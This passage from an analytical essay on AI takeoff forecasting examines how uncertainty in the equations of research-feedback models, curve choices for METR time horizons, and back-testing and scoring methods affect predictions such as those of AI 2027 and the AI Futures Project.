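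The calibration still lacks a number for the extra research a company gets from a more capable model, whereas the 26% is the share of work that AI leads. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial that measures the extra research directly. A trial could hardly detect a 15% difference between two models one ECI point apart, but it could compare models 4.5 points apart. With a return to research of 1, the better model would then have to double research effort to meet the condition, and that difference should be much easier to detect.

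## When the equations themselves may be wrong

The distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation describe uncertainty about the numbers in an equation. A simulation may draw thousands of values for λ and β, but every run uses the same law of motion, so if that law is wrong, every run contains the same error. The range of results is then too narrow, and better data on λ and β won't widen it.

The models behind AI 2027 show how large such an error can be. With its central values, the timeline model of April 2025 gave January 2027 for the first superhuman coder, an AI system that would far outperform a company's programmers. Its replacement gives December 2031. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing the newer model, attributes about one of those five years to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computation and staff. The remaining three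 years come mostly from changes to the equations. For example, the old model left out diminishing returns to software research, which is equivalent to setting β to zero in the law of motion. The developers hadn't realised that they were making this assumption, and they couldn't have put a distribution on β because it wasn't in the model.

### Stretching the law beyond its data

Jones wrote his equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Research effort in AI has grown faster, by roughly a factor of three a year at OpenAI, and full automation might multiply it a thousandfold almost at once. Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation could be badly wrong in conditions so far from those it was written for.

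One problem is that the law puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. With λ at 0.5, a billion times as many researchers would produce a year's progress every 17 minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. They describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the efficiency already reached limits how much extra effort can achieve. A simplified equation of this kind is

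dA/dt = θ · [½·A^ρ + ½·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

This is the CES function again, with efficiency in place of computation. If A and E both start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, extra effort can never speed up progress more than 32-fold. The two equations are almost indistinguishable for small changes in effort:

| Rise in research effort | Speed-up under the law of motion (λ = 0.5) | Speed-up with a limit on parallel work (ρ = −0.2) |
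|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 |
| 1 billion times | 32,000 | 30 |

No historical record of research effort could distinguish 1.41 from 1.40, so an analyst who fitted both equations to the same data would have no statistical reason to prefer either. Yet their outputs differ by a factor of three for a jump of the size modellers expect at full automation.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions another of the law's assumptions, that dA/dt is proportional to a power of A after full automation. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. If dA/dt is proportional to A·log A instead, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord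 thinks this exact form is fairly unlikely, since a small amount of duplicated work would rule it out.

More importantly for forecasters, he concludes that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole curve relating dA/dt to A, while any measurement covers only part of it. Suppose someone sees capability grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the early data look like the start of an explosion towards infinity. So a measured r above 1 is some evidence that progress would keep accelerating, but extending the curve beyond the data requires an assumption about its shape.

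### Algorithms that need more computation

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that capability C is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computation T, or C = A·T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the company trains with more computation.

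An invented example shows how much this matters. For ten years, training computation grows fourfold a year and capability 16-fold. AI then takes over all the research, the company gets no more chips, and algorithms improve for one year at ten times their old pace. The table gives three explanations that fit the first ten years perfectly.

| Equation | Explanation of the record | Rise in capability in the year after automation |
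|---|---|---|
| C = A·T | Algorithms improved fourfold a year | About 1 million times |
| C = min(A, T)·T, with A at a thirtieth of T | Algorithms improved fourfold a year | 30 times, all within three months |
| C = min(A, T)·T, with A above T | More computation produced all the gains | None |

If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, an analyst using the first equation would divide ln 4 by ln 2.5, get an r of 1.5, and predict that progress would keep accelerating. The division also gives 1.5 in the other two cases. In the last case, however, the analyst has mistaken growth in computation for algorithmic progress, and could not detect this mistake from the record because computation grew throughout the period.

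Cunningham and colleagues write that work on scale-dependent gains shows "conclusively" that C = A·T is wrong. That seems too strong, given how small the LSTM experiments were. They present the min equation only as an extreme case, and they also give a reason why progress might continue on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. A company that couldn't expand its runs would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent, though nobody knows how much it would find.

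### Narrow and broad capabilities

Takeoff models usually represent capability as one number. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into a narrow capability for improving algorithms and a broad capability for other valuable work. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research, so progress in algorithms can accelerate without broad capability accelerating too.

For example, suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to A^0.2, so it rises as A rises. Suppose also that efficiency gains become less useful for broad tasks, perhaps because training data for those tasks is scarce, so that the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency is proportional to A^(−0.3). The growth rate of broad capability is the product of the two, so it is proportional to A^(−0.1) and falls as A rises. One modeller could then correctly report accelerating progress in algorithms while another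 correctly reported slowing growth in what AI can do for the economy.

AI may also be able to improve only some of the algorithms used to build an AI model. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it 100 times as efficient raises it 1.98-fold. The gain always stays below 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived bursts of progress growth spurts and expect them to be common, because AI will probably help most where people can easily check its work. An estimate of r from the first months of automated research could therefore be accurate for those months but far too high for the following year.

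### How long each round takes

The law of motion assumes that better algorithms make the artificial researchers better immediately. In practice, the company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, so efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds.

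Chan and colleagues' forecast of 17 months for a tenfold speed-up holds the pace constant during each doubling. If the pace rises continuously instead, the forecast becomes 15 months. The lower rows of this table hold the pace constant until the next system is ready.

| Generation time | Pace is at least ten times faster after | Efficiency becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 15 months | 16.6 months |
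| 3 months | 18 months | Never |
| 6 months | 24 months | Never |
| 12 months | 36 months | Never |

A three-month delay removes the infinity but postpones the tenfold speed-up by only three months. Three months after that, the pace is about 65 times the original. For estimating when progress would become very fast, this correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about r. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies a version of the law with random fluctuations, says that researchers who apply the law to AI already treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down rather than as a prediction.

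Delays matter more later in a takeoff. Ord expects generation times to fall as AI takes over the work and then reach a floor. If each generation still improved AI by the same percentage, progress would settle into exponential growth at a much higher rate than before, and would flatten only when software approached its limits. A forecaster using the standard law would correctly predict the early acceleration but would expect it to continue for too long.

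Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts from a different equation and also finds that delays limit the speed. His central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It is the strength of the feedback from AI to research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company does. The number also changes over time. In Burtsev's example, research gets twice as hard when the remaining room for improvement halves. If the feedback stayed the same, the reproduction number would then fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and self-amplification would end.

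### Feedback the standard law leaves out

Other changes to the equations make acceleration more likely. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the research loop, which they calibrate at 0.56. Economic loops with a combined strength above 0.44 would therefore be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Checking this would require estimates of five more elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

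Ideas also spread between companies, which models of a single company leave out. Burtsev shows that an industry can be self-amplifying even if none of its companies would be on its own. Suppose a gain of 1 unit at either of two companies leads to a gain of 0.7 units at the same company in the next cycle and 0.4 at its rival. Each company's gains would fade without the other's. But if both gain 1 unit in the first cycle, each gains 1.1 in the next and 1.21 in the one after.

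### The curve behind AI 2027

In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal argued that the AI 2027 timeline model's result came largely from the choice of curve. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon using both an exponential curve, on which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, and a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The choice of curve can affect both a forecast and how sensitive it is to measurement error, as an invented example shows. Suppose the horizon is one hour and has to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That takes 11 doublings, and the first takes six months. On an exponential curve, the horizon gets there in 66 months. On a superexponential curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there in 41. Now suppose the starting measurement was 60 times too high and the horizon is really one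 minute. That adds six doublings, with the first still taking six months. The exponential forecast moves back by three years and the superexponential one by only nine months. On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months from either starting point.

Figures from the AI Futures Project partly support the criticism. With its central values, the old model gives January 2027 using the superexponential curve and September 2028 using the exponential one, a difference of 20 months. The newer model also uses a superexponential curve but gives December 2031. If the newer model is closer to the truth, the old model's other faults account for more of the error than the curve does.

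The authors have corrected those other faults but kept the curve as their default, though users can select an exponential one instead. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards at some stage. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the bend comes soon. Ord adds that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, and an AI system could reach that while still lacking other human abilities.

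The curve still matters in the newer model. With Daniel Kokotajlo's values for the other parameters, switching to an exponential curve delays the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the exponential curve predicts 2030 instead. So the dispute about the curve is also about which years of data to extrapolate.

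### Combining models and adding an error term

A modeller who can't choose between equations can give each one a probability and average the results. Suppose she gives 70% to an equation that implies a 58% chance of sustained acceleration, and 30% to one in which algorithms can't advance without more computation, so the chance is zero. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 58%, or about 41%.

Data can improve these weights when the equations make different predictions. In the chess record, the later results were 16 times as probable under the equation that included research effort as under the one that left it out, which would move equal weights to 94% and 6%. But the three explanations of the invented record above all predict the same past, so that record would not change the modeller's weights.

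Averaging also requires the models to predict the same event. The 58% from Davidson and Houlden's inputs, Tadepalli's 49% and the AI Futures simulation's 38% are probabilities of different events, because the models differ in which improvements and bottlenecks they include. Most of the models are also based on Jones's equation, so averaging them would not remove any error they share.

Another remedy is to add a random error to the model's output. If a modeller thinks faulty equations could make the calculated time too long or too short by up to a factor of three, the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated becomes a range of about 6 to 51 months. Past revisions can suggest how large the error should be. Counting from April 2025, the old AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in 21 months, and its replacement predicts one in 80 months, almost four times as long. This is only one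 comparison, and the replacement may also be wrong.

An error term of this kind can lengthen or shorten a takeoff, but it can't turn a slowdown into an acceleration, because multiplying the predicted time by three makes no difference when the model predicts that something will never happen. To allow for that possibility, the modeller has to put the error inside the equation. For instance, she could let r drift up or down at random as efficiency rises, instead of falling steadily as Davidson and Houlden assume, though she would still have to guess how far it might drift.

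A modeller can avoid choosing weights for the models by reporting each model's result separately. Readers then see which disagreements between the models change the answer. But someone who has to make a decision needs a single probability, so they will end up weighting the models privately, perhaps in favour of the one that matches what they already believed.

### Adjusting the output by judgement

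Some forecasters run one model and then change its output to allow for what it leaves out. According to the commenter who reported the AI Futures simulation's five-year median from automated coding to superintelligence, Eli Lifland's own median is two years. The probabilities that the AI Futures Project published are consistent with both figures:

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Simulation with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
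|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the simulation predicts, for two main reasons. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computation. The first reason explains why the middle row changes most. Hardware takes time to improve, so better hardware would speed up takeoff mainly in runs where software alone doesn't produce superintelligence within a year.

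Lifland thinks that unknown mistakes in the model would, on their own, make the true takeoff slower on average than the simulated one, but that the model's omissions outweigh them. His adjustment more than halves the median, and its size isn't based on a calculation. But the post publishes the unadjusted output and his reasons, so a reader who rejects the reasons can use the original figures. If the group later adds hardware research to the model, Lifland should drop the part of his adjustment that accounts for it, or he would count it twice.

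He has some evidence that his adjustments help. His median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. But he is comparing his estimate with a newer model from the same group, since no superhuman coder has arrived yet.

Kokotajlo also moves probability towards faster takeoffs, in a distribution he says he "just eyeballed". He trusts the model less for takeoff than for the date when AI automates coding. He thinks that at this stage, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about parameter values.

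### Guesses that look like evidence

The discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper included the objection that formal models make guesses look like evidence. The finding that 57% of runs produced three years of progress in one year depends largely on the guessed range for the initial speed-up, but a reader may assume that it rests on data.

One of the two researchers accepted part of the criticism and agreed that their range for the limits of software was too narrow. Their advice to trust at most one significant figure helps avoid false precision, but rounding 57% to 60% doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong. A wrong equation could change the answer by tens of percentage points.

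The usual defence of modelling is that people who forecast without a model make the same guesses without writing them down. This is a good reason to prefer a model to unaided intuition. Titotal could identify the curve in the AI 2027 model because the model was public, and nobody could have done that with a hunch. But people tend to treat a hunch as a guess, whereas they may repeat a percentage from a simulation without its assumptions. Davidson and Houlden could reduce that risk by printing, next to the 57%, the result of a rival equation, such as one in which algorithms stop improving AI until the company gets more chips.

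## Checking estimates against events and revising them

Nobody can check a takeoff forecast until a takeoff happens or fails to happen, but modellers can check a takeoff model's measurable short-term predictions, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete next year.

Checking a takeoff model against events mostly tests its estimate of the trend before takeoff. Suppose algorithms would improve threefold a year without help from AI. One model has AI speeding up that progress by 5% in 2025, and another has 10%. The feedback is twice as strong in the second model, but the two predict similar improvements for the year, 3.17-fold and 3.35-fold. Published estimates of the actual yearly improvement range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, which is too imprecise to tell the models apart.

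### Predicting later data from earlier data

In a back-test, a modeller fits the equations to the first part of a record and uses them to predict the rest, as Erdil and colleagues did with the chess engine. Old forecasts can serve the same purpose, with the advantage that nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the computation needed to match a human brain. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, her rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and his gives a 243-fold gain. Her figure came mainly from one study of an easy image-recognition target,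 and she had said she was least sure of this parameter.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced a similar miss. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* converts the participants' answers into yearly rates of algorithmic progress. The 90% interval was 1.2 to 1.6 times a year for superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and 1.4 to 1.7 times for experts. Epoch AI's 80% interval at the time was 1.6 to 4.5. The 2024 estimate of 2.7 times a year is above both panels' intervals and inside Epoch AI's. However, the panels' forecasts run to 2030, and the 2.7 figure is itself an estimate. Gundlach's figure of 1.6, which holds data and model size fixed, is inside the experts' interval and at the upper end of the superforecasters'.

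Davidson's 2023 model originally gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can. With newer data on computation and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both versions use the same equations, so the failure of the original estimate counts against its inputs but is little evidence about whether the equations are right.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually grade predictions of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by stating a probability she doesn't believe.

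Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey that provides an example. It asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the score is

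(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better. But three questions are far too few to judge anyone. If the stated probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three would still have happened about 12% of the time.

A score also needs a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament, has scored the 38 questions with known answers. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend. Takeoff models should be compared with a simple trend too, because if a complicated model predicts next year's benchmarks no better than a straight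 line, those predictions give no reason to trust its added complexity.

Takeoff models mostly produce ranges, and the natural way to test them is to check how often the outcomes fall inside. Suppose a modeller publishes 90% intervals for 10 quantities and 7 of the outcomes fall inside. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time, so the result suggests miscalibration but doesn't establish it. With 14 out of 20, the probability drops to about 1%. These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but benchmark scores aren't, since they all rise when models improve. A modeller who underestimates the general pace will miss nearly all of them, so 20 benchmarks provide much less evidence about calibration than 20 independent outcomes would.

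### The record of expert panels

FRI also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

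A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems at the time of the question, so a score of 33% means 5 correct answers. Earlier models had solved only one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get 5 or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and when many models take the test, the highest score is partly due to luck. The experts' estimates were probably too low, but this result alone doesn't show by how much.

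In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, already close to both medians. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run average but not the faster trend since 2024, so the experts may have given too little weight to recent years.

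In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions, and experts gave 24.6%. The largest surprise was an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Underestimation isn't universal, however. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks and too low on others:

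| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

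A modeller could use this record to correct an expert's forecast of next year's benchmarks, but it would be much harder to use it to correct estimates of r or of the speed-up from full automation. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. So weighting experts by their scores on questions like these, as Cooke's method requires, might do little to favour either side in the dispute about takeoff.

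### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains enough dated predictions for its creators to grade it. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The grades therefore test his central forecast from that time more than the whole group's views.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that progress the scenario expected to take 6 months took 12. The average pace across categories was between 58% and 66%, which the group summarises as about 65%. The average across individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computation, which it considers less informative than capabilities. That is a fair reason, but the choice of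 average affects the estimate as much as any of the data do.

The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when the group compared it with a typical run of its April 2025 model, but at 66% when the group used the scenario's originally published curve, which contained an error.

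The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the grade is low mostly because the graders had revised their estimate of the starting level. Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.15 to 1.40 in a year, and the graders now believe it rose from 1.05 to 1.20. That rise is 60% of the predicted one. But measured from the scenario's starting point, the speed-up has risen by only 0.05 of the expected 0.25, which gives a pace of 20%.

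In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for its forecasts. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slower than predicted, so the new figure and the earlier one don't measure the same thing. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, had earlier found that progress was only about a month behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2025.

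The grades are decent evidence about the trend up to 2026 but almost none about takeoff, because the scenario puts takeoff in 2027. The group extended the 65% pace to takeoff, which moved takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029 and lengthened it from one year to about a year and a half. This assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 would slow automated research in the same proportion, but a company could be behind schedule on benchmarks and still have an r of 2.

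### What moved the AI Futures forecasts

The same group has revised its forecast for the full automation of coding three times since AI 2027, and data played a different role each time.

| Revision | Change in the date | New data | Judgement and new equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later | Time horizons grew more slowly than predicted (0.6 years) | Smaller early speed-ups (2 years); computation for experiments (1 year); slower projected growth in computation and staff (1 year); other parameter values (0.4 years) |
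| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | METR's revised tasks; three new models | Shorter task length required for automated coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Surveys of coding speed-ups; company revenue; a test of research taste | Two new ways to set the requirement for automated coding |

In the December figures, only 0.6 years of the five-year version of the change came from a prediction that events had contradicted. The largest part came from correcting how much the model let AI speed up research before coding was fully automated. The old model ignored diminishing returns. It also interpolated early speed-ups that were too large, partly because of a programming bug. A back-test on time horizons would probably not have caught either fault, since both mostly affected later years.

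Three months later, Kokotajlo's median moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because new models kept to the fast trend. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had also lowered his estimate of the task length that AI must complete with 80% reliability before it could replace all of a company's programmers, from three years to one.

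A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another 6 months. On a steady exponential trend, the faster doubling time would account for about three quarters of the change and the lower requirement for about a quarter. The model's curve rises faster than an exponential, so the actual shift was smaller than 24 months.

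The group mentions no cut in Lifland's requirement, yet his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030. (In December he had said mid-2032.) This suggests that the data alone could have caused most of the change in Kokotajlo's median. Changing the requirement is still a concern because it makes the model harder to test. A forecaster who can change the requirement can fit almost any trend.

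The medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about 1.5 years earlier. So the new data shifted the predicted start of takeoff but barely changed its predicted length.

### The August 2026 revision

The group had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, adds revenue and the coding speed-up as alternatives. They like the speed-up best. Their simple version assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thinks AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that automated coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19:

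log₂(19) × 5 = 21 months

which gives May 2028. But the present speed-up is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, figures that METR itself considers too low. Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.04 gives April 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

The growth rate also relies on Anthropic's surveys, where the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group argues that bias in these answers matters little unless it has been increasing. That is true if people exaggerate the gain (the speed-up minus 1) by a constant factor, but exaggerating their total speed by a constant factor changes the growth rate. Dividing both answers by 1.2 gives 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain then doubles about every five weeks instead of every two months. Dividing by 1.5, the size of the error in METR's 2025 trial, turns the first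 answer into a slowdown, so no doubling time can be calculated.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, speed-ups and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three separate experiments would, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the rest of the model. He also counts the AI 2027 grading as a fourth method, although its grades include time horizons, speed-ups and revenue. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before he chose his own inputs.

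Two of the August changes do concern takeoff itself. The model now includes the time needed to train new systems, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised two inputs after seeing an unpublished test of research taste: how quickly AI's taste improves (from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale) and how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one (from 3.7 times to 4). If m, the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, is proportional to the first input and to the logarithm of the second, it rises by about 16%, from 0.248 to 0.29. That is still below his β of 0.315, so better taste alone wouldn't sustain acceleration in his median case, but each doubling would take only about 7% longer than the last, compared with 20% before.

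This is the clearest example so far of new evidence changing the estimate of a takeoff parameter, though the parameter's value is disputed. The AI Futures Project says the rate at which taste improves is the biggest reason Kokotajlo's and Lifland's takeoff forecasts differ, and Kokotajlo was already using a value of 3 for it. The group has published no timelines update since August.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that each year of data should, on average, narrow the range of possible dates. It said the range could still widen if progress disappoints, because the remaining probability would then spread over more distant years.

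### Why the tests are getting weaker

METR says its time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to build them and pay skilled people to complete them for comparison, and the cost rises with the length of the task. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027.

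This limit matters to takeoff modellers because they want to know whether the horizon's doubling time is shrinking. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon that doubles every 4 months reaches 128 hours in 12 months. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 128 hours only five weeks sooner. Modellers would need accurate measurements well beyond 16 hours to tell these curves apart.

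Modellers are therefore turning to indicators that are easier to get but harder to interpret. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company sets aside for customers. Speed-up estimates come largely from surveys. The companies report their own automation figures, which measure different things. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, while OpenAI's 100-fold rise concerns a share of computing. Neither is a speed-up, and an outsider can't convert one into the other or average them into a trend.

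The forecasts have also become harder to score. The group defines automated coding as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a choice that no company is likely to face. Since August, its forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the model if a government or a company slows development. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt wanted Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to be more precise and to come with intermediate predictions, a complaint that applies more widely.

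Better measurements would be especially valuable now because AI may soon cause a jump in research effort, which the historical record lacks and which could help modellers estimate λ separately from β. Suppose algorithms had been improving threefold a year, and AI then doubled effective research effort within a few months. The law of motion implies that algorithms would then improve about 5.3-fold a year if λ is 0.6 and 3.9-fold if it is 0.3. To infer λ from that difference, a modeller would need to know that effort had doubled, but current estimates of the coding speed-up range from 1.04 to 4.
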